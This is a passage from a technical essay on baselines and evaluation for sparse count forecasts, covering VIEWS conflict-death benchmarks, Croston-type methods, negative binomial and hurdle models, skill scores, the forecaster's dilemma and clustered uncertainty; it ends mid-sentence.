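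The mean squared error can't exceed the largest error times the mean absolute error, so the largest error was at least $1{,}134{,}237 / 9.78 \approx 116{,}000$ deaths. If all of the squared error had come from one of the 13,110 cells, and that cell's error had been the same every month, the error would have been $\sqrt{1{,}134{,}237 \times 13{,}110} \approx 122{,}000$ deaths. The carried count was therefore about 116,000 to 122,000 deaths in a single cell.

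The place was almost certainly in Ethiopia. The grid covers only Africa and the Middle East, which excludes Ukraine, and UCDP put deaths in eastern Ukraine that October at at least 2,300. According to PRIO, the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region caused over 100,000 battle-related deaths in 2022. So many people are unlikely to have died in one month in a square 55 km wide. More likely, the dataset assigns an estimate for a longer period or a wider area to one month and one cell.

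The parties to the Tigray war signed a peace agreement at the start of November 2022, so the benchmark repeated the war's worst recorded month for a year afterwards. Its Poisson distribution had a mean of 119,000, the midpoint of the range above, and gave almost no probability to fewer than 117,000 deaths in a month.

At grid level, missing a count of 119,000 in October 2022 added about 0.76 to the all-zero forecast's average CRPS for that year, while carrying that count forward added about 9.1 to the last-value benchmark's average for 2023. At country level, the same count accounts for roughly 100 of the 158 points in the benchmark's six-year average. That average therefore mostly reflects one extreme count and doesn't show that the last value is generally three times as bad as zero.

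The benchmark based on the past twelve months also included October 2022, but only as one of twelve possible outcomes. In a quiet month, a count with a weight of 1/12 adds 1/144 of its size to the CRPS, because the score squares the probability. A count of 119,000 therefore adds about 830, instead of the almost 119,000 it would add if it were the only forecast outcome.

### The grid and the pull of zero

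The grid benchmarks follow the same designs, with one addition that combines a cell's past twelve months with those of its eight neighbours, giving 108 values. The averages for 2018 to 2023 are:

| Grid benchmark | CRPS | Binned log score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero | 0.45 | 0.11 | 8.98 |
| Last value | 2.15 | 0.13 | 42.39 |
| Cell's past 12 months | 0.51 | 0.09 | 10.03 |
| Cell's and neighbours' past 12 months | 0.45 | 0.09 | 8.61 |
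| Pooled past 240 months | 0.45 | 0.11 | 8.98 |

The last-value benchmark had a worse CRPS than all-zero in all six years, so its poor result here does not depend on the spike. At country level, it beat all-zero in each year from 2018 to 2021. Violence is much more likely to continue from one year to the next in a whole country than in a single square of the map.

Hegre and colleagues call the benchmark with neighbours "considerably better" than all-zero in their preprint, but drop "considerably" in the journal article. The more detailed yearly figures from Mittermaier and colleagues support the change. The benchmark with neighbours averages 0.448 and all-zero averages 0.449, and all-zero was ahead in both 2018 and 2023. The benchmark with neighbours has a larger advantage on the interval score, at about 4%, and on the log score.

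The pooled benchmark has the same interval score as the all-zero forecast because its 90% intervals contain only zeros. Mittermaier and colleagues found that at most 1.9% of the samples in any of its forecasts are non-zero, below the 5% needed to raise the upper end of the interval. They describe the samples as draws from each cell's own history, while the organisers describe a common pool. The low maximum fits a common pool better, since a cell with a long war would have non-zero counts in far more than 1.9% of its months.

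Twelve values are also too few to describe a sparse distribution well. If months are independent, a forecast made from the past $n$ counts has an expected CRPS $1 + 1/n$ times that of the true distribution. In the example series, twelve months give $2.25 \times 13/12 \approx 2.44$, slightly worse than all-zero's 2.40. It takes 15 months to beat all-zero, even though the past counts are drawn from the true distribution.

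The number of samples matters even more for the binned log score. For 2018, Mittermaier and colleagues report a score of 0.86 for the benchmark that uses a cell's past twelve months as its forecast, while Hegre and colleagues report 0.08. The organisers expand every forecast to 1,000 samples before adding one sample to each of the 11 bins. Adding the 11 samples to the original twelve instead would explain the higher score. Twelve zeros would then give zero a probability of 13/23, and every quiet cell would score 0.82. All-zero scores 0.09 in both sets of results, so the benchmark either narrowly beats it or scores about nine times worse, depending on whether the forecast is expanded first.

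### Live forecasts for 2024 and 2025

The main test used months that had not yet happened, July 2024 to June 2025. In its standings as of February 2025, PRIO reported that the conflictology benchmark was ahead of every team at both country and grid level. At country level, Randahl and Vegelius's Markov model and Patrick Brandt's Bayesian negative binomial model followed closely.

The organisers did not use conflictology as an official benchmark because they had added it only after the challenge began, on the advice of the scoring committee. One team, Drauz and Becker, had built its entry on the same idea from the start. The interim lead suggests that the official benchmarks were too easy to beat, since a team could outperform both the all-zero and last-value forecasts and still do worse than a list of twelve past counts.

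Mittermaier and colleagues report that their tree-based models ranked first among contributions on the grid over the full period. The ranking does not show whether they overtook conflictology, because the organisers list benchmarks separately from contributions. The organisers also planned to score the live forecasts against UCDP's provisional monthly counts, so later corrections to those counts could change a close ranking.

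## Baselines that keep a chance of non-zero counts

The list of twelve past counts that led the live VIEWS forecasts still gives violence some chance after a quiet month, which a last-value forecast does not. Several other simple forecasts do the same for units with some history. To compare them, take one year of counts with sizes from the example series:

$$0,\; 0,\; 5,\; 0,\; 0,\; 1,\; 0,\; 0,\; 5,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0$$

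The last value and the median are both 0, and the mean is 0.92.

### Croston's method and its variants

Croston's method keeps two running estimates, the average size of a non-zero count, $z$, and the average gap between non-zero months, $G$. In a month with a count of $y_t > 0$ that comes $g_t$ months after the previous event, it moves each estimate part of the way towards the new observation:

$$z_t = z_{t-1} + \alpha\,(y_t - z_{t-1}), \qquad G_t = G_{t-1} + \beta\,(g_t - G_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{y}_{t+1} = \frac{z_t}{G_t} .$$

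The estimates do not change in a month with a zero count. The smoothing constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1, and Croston recommended values from 0.05 to 0.2 for intermittent demand.

Croston's forecast is too high on average because it divides by a fluctuating estimate of the gap between non-zero counts. If the true gap is 5, an estimate of 4 raises the forecast by more than an estimate of 6 lowers it. The Syntetos-Boylan version multiplies the forecast by $1 - \beta/2$ to offset this. In the independent example series with $\beta = 0.2$, Croston's forecast averages about 9% above the true mean of 2.4, and the corrected forecast averages about 2% below it.

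The Teunter-Syntetos-Babai version (TSB) replaces the gap with the chance of a non-zero month, $q$, and updates that chance every month:

$$q_t = q_{t-1} + \beta\,(x_t - q_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{y}_{t+1} = q_t\, z_t ,$$

where $x_t$ is 1 in a non-zero month and 0 in an empty one.

The first six months of the short series give starting values of 3 for the size, 3 for the gap and 1/3 for the chance. The table below shows the forecasts from there, with both constants set to 0.2. The last column adds another year of zeros.

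| Forecast | After month 6 | After month 9 | After month 12 | After month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croston | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Syntetos-Boylan | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| TSB | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Mean of up to 12 past months | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Last value | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Croston's method and the Syntetos-Boylan version update only when an event occurs, so their forecasts can't approach zero during an empty spell, however long it lasts. The forecasts can even fall after an event, when they should rise. If a count of 5 arrives in month 25, the 16-month gap since the last event lowers Croston's forecast from 1.13 to 0.66, while the TSB forecast rises from 0.04 to 0.78.

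TSB multiplies its estimated chance of a non-zero count by $1 - \beta$ after each empty month, so the estimate approaches zero but reaches it only through rounding. This decline is right for a part that customers have stopped using, which is the case TSB was designed for, but wrong for the clustered example series, where the chance of an onset stays at 5% however long the quiet spell. Starting from the long-run chance of 20%, TSB's estimate falls below 5% after seven empty months with $\beta = 0.2$ and after 28 with $\beta = 0.05$. Quiet spells last 20 months on average.

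In *Intermittent demand forecasting*, Babai, Syntetos and Teunter (2014) advise a small smoothing constant for TSB because it updates its estimated chance of a non-zero count in every period. TSB adapts at the same speed as Croston's method only if its constant is roughly Croston's multiplied by the share of non-zero periods.

No method is consistently best in tests on real demand. In *The accuracy of intermittent demand estimates* (2005), Syntetos and Boylan's version of Croston's method forecast demand for 3,000 automotive parts better than the original method, exponential smoothing and a moving average. Babai and colleagues used 3,000 automotive parts and 5,000 Royal Air Force parts with much sparser demand. On the Air Force parts, the all-zero forecast had the lowest scaled absolute error but did badly for stock control, similar to the result in Teunter and Duncan's test.

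Croston's original method gave the best trade-off between stock held and orders delayed on those parts, despite its bias. TSB did best only on the automotive parts with falling demand. Choosing the smoothing constants separately for each part gave much worse forecasts than choosing one set for all parts, because a single sparse series has too few events to tune them.

### Past values as equally likely outcomes

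All of these methods produce a single number. A forecaster who needs a distribution can treat the past $w$ counts as equally likely outcomes, as the conflictology benchmark does with $w = 12$. For the short series, this gives a 75% chance of 0, an 8% chance of 1 and a 17% chance of 5.

The only setting is the window length. Drauz and Becker used this idea in their VIEWS challenge entry and tuned their forecasts for each country and horizon. Babai and colleagues' result is a reason to be cautious about tuning each unit separately, though countries at war have far more non-zero months than aircraft parts do.

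A short window keeps up with changes but contains few events. The table gives the expected CRPS in the clustered example series, where the all-zero forecast scores 2.40 at every horizon.

| Past months used | One month ahead | Twelve months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.57 | 3.25 |
| 12 | 2.35 | 2.63 |
| 60 | 2.28 | 2.34 |
| 120 | 2.27 | 2.29 |

A forecast based on the past twelve months of counts beats the all-zero forecast one month ahead but clearly loses to it twelve months ahead, where beating it takes about 36 months of history. Longer windows do better throughout because the example series always returns to the same long-run average. Real conflicts start and end, so old counts can be misleading. Forecasters therefore have to use past data to find the window that best balances more history against more relevant history.

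The last value can also become a distribution without the Poisson assumption. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, which forecasts West Nile virus, describes the baseline used by the main American forecasting projects for influenza and COVID-19. This baseline adds past changes to the latest count, including each change with its sign reversed, so that the median stays at the latest count. It then replaces negative results with 0. For the short series, it gives a 73% chance of 0, 9% of 1 and 18% of 5, whereas the Poisson version would give a 100% chance of 0.

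After an empty record, both methods still forecast a certain zero.

### Negative binomial and hurdle models

The negative binomial distribution is a standard choice for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Snyder and colleagues explain how it can arise when a Poisson number of customers each order a random quantity. It has a mean $\mu$ and a second parameter $k$ that controls the spread:

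$$P(Y=0) = \left(\frac{k}{k+\mu}\right)^{k}, \qquad \text{variance} = \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{k} .$$

A small $k$ gives many zeros and a long tail. The simplest way to fit $k$ is to match the mean and variance of the data, which gives $k = \mu^2 / (\text{variance} - \mu)$. With the true mean and variance of the independent example series, $k$ is 0.06 and the chance of a zero is 80%, within half a percentage point of the true value. The expected CRPS is 2.28, close to the 2.25 of the true distribution and far better than the 3.29 of a Poisson with the same mean. The fitted distribution gives counts of 50 or more a chance of only about 1%, against a true 4%, because it spreads the tail over sizes that never occur in this series.

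A hurdle model forecasts occurrence and size separately. With $q$ as the chance of a non-zero month and $g(y)$ as the distribution of sizes,

$$P(Y=0) = 1 - q, \qquad P(Y=y) = q\,g(y) \ \text{ for } y \ge 1 .$$

Snyder and colleagues model the size as 1 plus a Poisson count. A forecaster can also take the sizes from other regions, and might prefer to when a series has only three events. The table shows forecasts for month 13 of the short series.

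| Forecast | 0 | 1 to 5 | 6 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past 12 counts | 75% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Negative binomial | 66% | 31% | 4% | almost nil |
| Hurdle, 1 plus a Poisson count | 75% | 22% | 3% | almost nil |
| Hurdle, sizes as in the example series | 75% | 20% | 0 | 5% |

Only the forecast with borrowed sizes leaves a real chance of a count of 50. A year of data from the independent example series contains no 50 about 61% of the time, so a forecaster who uses only the region's own record will usually leave out the outcome that matters most. The drawback of borrowing is that the forecast for a region of small clashes then includes a chance of a massacre based on data from elsewhere.

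The split can also produce spurious zeros. Some forecasters convert the first-stage probability to a yes or no at a 50% cutoff and forecast a size only after a "yes". In the clustered version, the chance of an event after an empty month is 5%, so they would forecast 0 after every empty month. Multiplying that chance by the average size gives the correct mean of 0.6.

The chance in a hurdle model can change over time. Snyder and colleagues use the update

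$$q_t = (1 - \phi - \alpha)\,\bar{q} + \phi\, q_{t-1} + \alpha\, x_{t-1} ,$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the long-run chance and $x_{t-1}$ is again 1 after a non-zero month and 0 after an empty one. If $\phi + \alpha = 1$, the long-run term disappears and the update has the same form as TSB's. Simulated futures from such a model end up stuck at zero, because each empty month makes the next one more likely. Any smaller total sets a floor under the chance. With $\phi = 0$, $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\bar{q} = 0.2$, the formula gives 5% after an empty month and 80% after a non-zero one, exactly the clustered example series.

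### The evidence from West Nile virus

County counts of human West Nile virus cases in the United States are a good test of these baselines because they are sparse and occasionally large. About 88% of counties report no severe cases in an average year, and the largest county outbreak from 2005 to 2020 had 239 severe cases.

Keyel and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models*, compared ten baselines by CRPS on yearly counts from 2004 to 2021. They split the counties into 159 with cases in at least half of the years and 1,880 with cases in fewer years.

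| Baseline | Years ranked first, frequent cases | Years ranked first, infrequent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | 8 | 9 |
| Past values as outcomes | 5 | 0 |
| All-zero | 2 | 8 |
| Previous year's count | 0 | 0 |
| County mean as a single number | 0 | 0 |

Other baselines had three other wins in the frequent group and one in the infrequent group. In the infrequent group, the all-zero forecast and the negative binomial did not differ significantly over the whole period, and a longer record did not significantly improve any baseline. The study left out 1,069 counties that never had a case, which a forecaster in 2004 could not have done, so we can conclude little from the result about places with no recorded cases.

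The negative binomial is also hard for elaborate models to beat. Holcomb, Mathis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of an open forecasting challenge*, assessed forecasts from 15 teams for the 2020 season, when 181 of 3,108 counties had cases. They used the log score without its minus sign, so scores closer to zero are better, and set a floor of −10 for any county. Only one team scored above a negative binomial fitted to each county's past cases, and its lead of 0.007 was far from significant.

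The all-zero forecast scores −10 in each of the 181 counties with cases, which makes its average −0.58 over all counties. The teams' combined final forecast scored −0.25, and the negative binomial did better still. One season is a small test, but *Multi‐Model Prediction of West Nile Virus Neuroinvasive Disease With Machine Learning* covers 2015 to 2021 and also found no significant gain over a negative binomial, even with random forests and neural networks.

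Holcomb and colleagues add that outbreaks far above a county's usual level remain hard to predict. A distribution fitted to past cases gives such outbreaks a small chance every year but doesn't predict which year one will occur.

### Blending the last value with the average

A forecaster who doesn't know how far to trust the latest count can take a weighted average of it and the long-run mean $\mu$. Allan Murphy, who recounted the Finley affair, recommended such a blend in 1992 as a reference forecast for meteorology. The weight that minimises expected squared error is the correlation $\rho_h$ between counts $h$ months apart:

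$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = \rho_h\, y_T + (1 - \rho_h)\,\mu, \qquad \text{expected squared error} = \sigma^2 (1 - \rho_h^2) .$$

This error is never higher than that of the long-run mean or the last value. After a month with no events, the blend is $(1-\rho_h)\mu$, which is above zero if the data used to calculate the mean contain at least one event.

In the clustered example series, the weight on the latest count should be small from the start. A forecaster can instead blend the latest state (1 if the month was non-zero, 0 if it was empty) with the long-run 20% chance of a non-zero month, then multiply the result by the average non-zero count of 12.

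| Months ahead | Weight on the latest count | Weight on the latest state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Blending counts lowers the expected squared error one month ahead only slightly, from 95.8 to 92.7. After a month with a count of 1, the blended forecast is 2.1, although the true mean for the next month is 9.6. Blending states lowers the error to 82.9. Its forecasts are the true means, 9.6 after any non-zero month and 0.6 after an empty one. A baseline that repeats the last value to forecast a year ahead gives that value a weight of 1, although the best weight is close to 0.

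A correlation estimated from a single sparse series is very noisy, so it is safer to pool the series and estimate one weight for each horizon. The long-run mean can also be estimated from pooled data, as with the shrinkage estimates for regions with little history.

### The case for simple history-based models

The blend is a basic autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own recent values. In *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (2025), Chadefaux and Schincariol argue that autoregressive models are the theoretically appropriate tool for conflict data, not just a convenient baseline. They report that these models matched or beat more complex ones across several countries and specifications, and that structural covariates, such as a country's wealth or political system, often added little or made forecasts worse. They argue that this is because conflict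 leads to more conflict, comes in bursts and adapts quickly, while structural conditions change slowly.

Covariates also add little in other recent work. In the Middle East, *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* gives low weight to population, economic activity and distance from the capital once the model includes recent violence. Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, trained random forests on communal violence in West Africa from 2012 to 2019 and forecast 2020. Data on the environment or on governance improved the forecasts of models without conflict history. Once conflict history was included, neither made a real difference, and results often varied more between runs of the same model than between models. They suggest that past violence already reflects the effects of drought or bad government.

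By contrast, *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* reports that its neural network, HydraNet, consistently outperformed simple history-based models. But HydraNet also uses only past deaths, so this is evidence that a flexible model can get more out of the history, and covariates may still add little.

The defence is convincing as a reason to include a fitted history-based model in every comparison, but much weaker as a claim about early warning. *The geometry of conflict* acknowledges that its own autoregressive model forecasts only cells with deaths in the previous twelve months. Those cells account for most future deaths, so the model can have a low average error without forecasting any violence in new places. The paper adds that training on overall error does little to favour onset predictions, because the rare correct ones reduce the error too little to offset the false alarms.

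A simple autoregressive model with the same settings everywhere gives the same forecast for every region that had a zero count the month before, so it can't help decide which of them to watch. Despite their results, Mittermaier and Gottwick state that past violence can't predict newly emerging conflict. They see the most promise in news and internet text, the approach that Mueller and Rauh take in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*.

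### Skill scores and the choice of reference

Researchers usually report the comparison with a baseline as a skill score. If $S$ is an error measure for which lower is better, and 0 is perfect,

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{model}}}{S_{\text{reference}}} .$$

A skill of 0 means the model is no better than the reference, and 1 means it has no error. A skill of 20% means the model's error is 20% lower than the reference's.

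The score divides by the reference's error, so it is undefined when that error is zero. In the clustered version, this happens with an all-zero reference in 46% of one-year tests, because no events occur that year. A model that also forecasts 0 then gets 0/0, and any model that leaves a chance of an event gets a positive error divided by zero.

A bad reference forecast inflates the skill score. The table gives the skill of three forecasts against four references, measured by expected CRPS one month ahead in the clustered version.

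| Model | Against last value | Against all-zero | Against past 12 months | Against long-run distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past 12 months | 35% | 2% | 0% | −4% |
| Long-run distribution | 37% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| True probabilities | 47% | 21% | 19% | 15% |

The long-run distribution ignores recent counts, yet a paper could truthfully report that it reduces error by 37% compared with persistence. The improvement over persistence was even larger in the VIEWS benchmarks for 2023, where a forecast based on a country's past twelve months had a skill of 93% against the last value but 6% against all-zero.

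*Mind the Baseline* (Stapper and Funk, 2025) compared ten kinds of baseline using real forecasting projects for COVID-19 and influenza. The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline used. No baseline met all of the paper's criteria, and well-calibrated baselines did not necessarily forecast well.

The share of models that beat the baseline can also change when the baseline's design stays the same. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. The baseline may have been easier to beat in the second season, so the rise does not prove that the models improved.

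Stapper and Funk found that the choice of baseline could also change the ranking of models. This can happen when analysts calculate skill separately for each place or week and then average the results, because places or weeks where the baseline does well then count for more. Dividing every model's overall error by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

Hydrologists have a related problem with their standard skill score, which uses the mean observed river flow as its reference. *The impact of benchmark selection on spatial patterns of model evaluation metrics* (Coderre, Knoben and colleagues, 2026) links this choice to strong spatial patterns in the scores. This mean also depends on data from the period being forecast, so forecasters could not have used it at the time. A reference for conflict or demand should use only the data the model had.

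Beck, Dovern and Vogl (2025), in *Mind the Naive Forecast!*, write that machine-learning studies of volatile economic and financial series mostly omit a naive baseline and compare complex models only with each other. Under the guidelines in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, researchers should include a comparison model where possible and justify their choice.

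For a sparse series, a defensible main reference is the simple forecast that did best on earlier data, under the same score and at the same horizon. For the CRPS, that will often be a list of past counts or a negative binomial. If the claim is that a model anticipates change, the blend of the latest state and the long-run chance is a harder test, because it already includes the information in the persistence forecast. The all-zero forecast should be included alongside both. Whoever runs the test should choose all of these baselines before seeing the results, because the choice can change the headline result in the table above from 37% to zero.

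## Averaging over empty units and reporting results

A headline result also depends on how analysts combine thousands of scores into one number. Most take a plain average over all units and months, and on sparse data nearly all the scores come from places where nothing happened.

### How empty units shrink a difference

Suppose a map has 10,000 regions. Counts in 100 of them follow the clustered example series, and the other 9,900 never have an event. The active regions have an expected total of 240 events a month, so the all-zero forecast has a total CRPS of 240. A forecaster who knows every probability one month ahead has a total of 191. Averaged over all 10,000 regions, the scores are 0.0240 and 0.0191, which a table with two decimals would both show as 0.02.

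The percentage difference stays at 21% because both forecasts score exactly 0 in the 9,900 empty regions, so percentages and totals are easier to interpret here than averages.

Real models rarely score exactly 0 in quiet regions. If a model gives each of the 9,900 quiet regions a 1% chance of an event, with event sizes like those in the example series, its total score rises by about 4. With a 3.6% chance, it rises by 49, which cancels the model's advantage in the active regions.

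### Tree-based models on the conflict grid

Mittermaier and colleagues had to interpret differences of this kind. Each of their test years has 157,320 cell-months (13,110 cells over 12 months), and between 1,277 and 1,683 of them had deaths. That is about 1%, compared with under 0.4% in the average month of their training data.

Their main model is a hurdle model with separate decision trees for the chance of any deaths in a cell and for the number of deaths. If the chance is 3%, the forecast consists of 30 non-zero samples and 970 zeros. The chance never falls to zero, so no cell gets an all-zero forecast.

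| Year | CRPS, all-zero | CRPS, tree model | Difference | Reduction in CRPS | Reduction in binned log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.130 | 0.014 | 10% | 26% |
| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.101 | 0.014 | 12% | 30% |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 0.014 | 11% | 31% |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.925 | 0.015 | 1.6% | 29% |
| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.127 | 0.010 | 0.9% | 30% |
| 2023 | 0.224 | 0.215 | 0.009 | 4.0% | 29% |

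The difference in CRPS was almost the same in each of the first four years. The percentage reduction fell from 11% to 1.6% between 2020 and 2021 because deaths rose sevenfold, which raised both scores. Over the six years, the correlation between the model's CRPS and the number of deaths is 0.99998, so readers can learn almost nothing about the model from year-to-year changes in its score. The reduction in the log score, which limits the effect of large counts, was steady.

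Even the summary over all six years depends on the order of the calculations. Averaging the scores and then computing the reduction gives 2.9%, while computing each year's percentage reduction and then averaging gives 6.6%.

The model had a higher absolute error than the all-zero forecast in 2018 (0.149 against 0.144), 2022 and 2023. For this comparison, the researchers reduced each distribution to its most likely value after smoothing, which is above zero only in the most violent cells. Absolute error therefore does not reflect the small chances of violence the model assigned elsewhere, although those chances are the reason for forecasting a distribution.

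### What a difference of 0.007 means

Mittermaier and colleagues' best models beat the best benchmark by an average of only 0.007 on the CRPS. To judge whether this matters, they simulated outcomes with the same number of non-zero cell-months as each test year, drawing the sizes from past counts below 1,000. They started with nearly perfect forecasts, Poisson distributions centred on the simulated counts, and made them worse by swapping some of the informative ones with all-zero forecasts from empty cells. At 80% accuracy in 2018, for example, 255 of the 1,277 informative forecasts were in the wrong place.

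Each drop of ten percentage points in accuracy raised the CRPS by 0.018 with the 2018 share of non-zero cells and by 0.027 with the 2023 share. A difference of 0.007 therefore corresponds to about 45 to 50 more cell-months with an informative forecast in the right place. (In a second set of runs, they also moved the forecasts up or down by as much as 50 deaths, and accuracy then made less difference to the score.)

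A swapped forecast adds roughly its count to the error twice, once as a missed event and once as a false alarm, whereas an all-zero forecast adds only the missed event. A model that puts about half of its informative forecasts in the wrong place would therefore score no better on accuracy than the all-zero forecast.

Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that their improvement is real and not random variation. Their simulation shows that a small number can represent a meaningful improvement. But because it measures the effect of misplaced forecasts and not how much the real score differences vary, it can't establish that the improvement would recur in another year. It also leaves out counts above 1,000, and the real scores for 2021 and 2022 lie outside its range.

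### One cell-month in 2021

Those two years lie outside the range because of a few very large counts. The all-zero forecast's absolute error for 2021 implies about 148,000 deaths on the grid, and its squared error implies that the squares of the monthly counts add up to 12.9 billion. Both totals can be right only if a single cell-month had between about 105,000 and 113,000 deaths, or 71% to 77% of the year's total. The cell was probably in Ethiopia, because Hegre and colleagues report that nine of the ten country-months with the highest CRPS were in Ethiopia or Ukraine, and the grid doesn't cover Ukraine.

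That one count makes squared error useless for comparing forecasts in 2021. The three tree-based models and five benchmarks all have mean squared errors between 81,843.0 and 81,844.9. The last-value forecast's error is 1.3 lower than the main tree model's. Forecasting one death instead of none in the extreme cell-month would have lowered the mean squared error by about the same amount.

Less extreme concentrations of deaths also affect the average. The three deadliest cells in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* had a total of 23,036 deaths over twelve months. Averaged over the 13,110 cells of this grid, those deaths alone would give the all-zero forecast a CRPS of 0.146, slightly more than its score for the whole grid in 2018.

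An analyst can recalculate the scores without the largest events to see how much they matter. A cleaner method is to cap the counts, for instance by treating anything above 1,000 deaths as 1,000 in both the outcomes and the forecast samples. The capped CRPS adds up only the scores on threshold questions below 1,000, so forecasters still have no reason to misreport their beliefs. The table should also include the uncapped score, because the cap leaves out real deaths.

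### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the units where something happened is misleading, even when many units are empty. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if evaluators look only at disasters, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time.

In the independent example series, the honest forecaster reports either the true mean, 2.4, or the true distribution. The exaggerating forecaster reports either 12, which is the mean of the non-zero months, or a distribution that has the right sizes for non-zero months but gives an empty month zero probability.

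| Forecast | Squared error, non-zero months | Squared error, all months | CRPS, non-zero months | CRPS, all months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero | 508 | 102 | 12.0 | 2.40 |
| Honest | 456 | 96 | 10.6 | 2.25 |
| Exaggerated | 364 | 188 | 8.2 | 4.68 |

In non-zero months the exaggerated forecast is the best of the three on both measures, and over all months it is by far the worst. A proper score loses its guarantee once the evaluator multiplies it by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome. If $g(y)$ is the true probability of a count $y$, the forecast with the best expected score becomes

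$$f^*(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\sum_z w(z)\,g(z)} .$$

Leaving out empty months means setting $w(0) = 0$ and every other weight to 1. The best forecast then assigns zero probability to an empty month, even though 80% of months are empty.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster forecasts the true distribution of each outcome, and an "extremist" forecasts the same distribution shifted upwards by 2.5. Over all outcomes, the first has a CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05. For the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scores better, with 0.79 against 0.96. The reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, so the problem is most serious where outcomes are hardest to predict, as with conflict onsets.

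Grouping months by outcome also makes good forecasts look biased. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, discusses supermarket forecasts in which every item that sold nothing appears over-forecast, because its forecast was above zero. In the clustered example series, a forecaster who always reports the true mean seems to forecast too high for empty months, with an average forecast of 1.05, and too low for non-zero months, with an average forecast of 7.8 against an average count of 12.

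Tichy recommends grouping by the forecast instead. The months with a forecast of 0.6 then have an average count of 0.6, and the months with a forecast of 9.6 have an average of 9.6.

### Ranking by country

In the country-by-country rankings by Mittermaier and colleagues, such a selection changed which forecast came first. Across all 80 countries and six years, the all-zero forecast had the best mean CRPS rank, 2.08, while their main model had 3.70 and came fifth of six, behind four of the benchmarks. Without the country-years that had no deaths, the main model's mean CRPS rank improved to 2.43, against 3.24 for all-zero, and the model came first on the CRPS, the log score and the interval score.

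The first ranking penalizes the model unfairly. In a country with no recent violence, most benchmarks forecast only zeros and share first place if the year stays peaceful. The model comes last because it always assigns a small probability to deaths. A single sample of five deaths among 999 zeros adds only 0.000005 to the CRPS of an empty cell-month, but the ranking doesn't reflect how small that loss is.

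The second ranking is subject to the forecaster's dilemma, because nobody knew in advance which countries would have deaths. Of the 80 countries, 32 had no deaths in any of the six years, and each year at least 39 had none. The restriction therefore removed at least 42 country-years from countries that had violence in another test year. A model is most likely to raise false alarms in those country-years, and the ranking doesn't count those alarms.

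The restricted ranking still has some merit. A country-year with violence consists mostly of empty cell-months, so a model that exaggerated everywhere would still lose points. Much of the selection was also predictable, since the 32 peaceful countries stayed peaceful throughout. When all cells are included, the model beats the all-zero forecast on all three scores in every test year. These scores are better evidence of an improvement than the restricted ranking, which is reasonable evidence of where the improvement comes from.

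### Grouping by prior history

As with the Brier scores for a rise, the remedy is to group results by what forecasters knew at the time, such as whether a region had deaths in the past year. When comparing two models, grouping by a region's history is better than grouping by the forecasts, because both models then have the same groups.

*The geometry of conflict* does this for its ShapeFinder model. It defines active zones as clusters of at least two nearby cells with deaths in the previous twelve months. In tests from 2013 to 2023, these zones contained on average more than 90% of the deaths in the following six months, but only about 75% of the cells with deaths. The remaining cells were mostly small onsets elsewhere.

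ShapeFinder had a slightly lower squared error than the much more elaborate VIEWS model even outside the zones, where ShapeFinder always forecasts zero. It had a clear advantage inside the zones.

The paper suggests judging models by their error in active zones and by a measure that strongly rewards correct onset forecasts elsewhere. The second measure is risky because, if it counts only the onsets a model caught, a model can score well by predicting onsets everywhere. A Brier or log score over all the quiet cells also penalizes false alarms.

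Evaluators who care mostly about large events can weight the threshold questions in the CRPS instead of the outcomes. Lerch and colleagues call this the threshold-weighted CRPS. If the score for the independent example series includes only the questions about whether the count exceeds 5, 6 and so on, the honest distribution scores 1.73, the all-zero forecast 1.80 and the exaggerated distribution 2.88, so exaggeration no longer improves the score. However, weighting doesn't make a short test more informative. In most of the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests with weighted scores were no better at detecting the superior forecast than tests with ordinary scores.

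### How certain is a difference in scores?

A difference between two average scores needs an interval, and the number of cells is a poor guide to its width. Cells in the same war have similar errors, and so do successive months. If each cluster has $m$ observations and any two of them have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,r .$$

*The geometry of conflict* compares ShapeFinder with VIEWS on about 37,800 cell-months from 111 active zones, or about 340 per zone. Even a correlation of 0.05 within zones would make the standard error about four times as large as it would be if the cell-months were independent.

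The paper calculates standard errors by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of observations, which assumes that the observations are independent. ShapeFinder's average advantage, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of absolute errors (with 1 added to each), is 0.220, with a 95% interval from about 0.213 to 0.228 under this assumption. The averages for the four test periods are 0.325, 0.201, 0.153 and 0.207. Treating each period as one observation gives an interval from about 0.11 to 0.34, which still excludes zero but is about fifteen times as wide.

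The standard method for a single series, the Diebold–Mariano test, divides the average score difference by a standard error that allows for correlation over time. For forecasts $k$ months ahead, Lerch and colleagues describe a version that uses the variance

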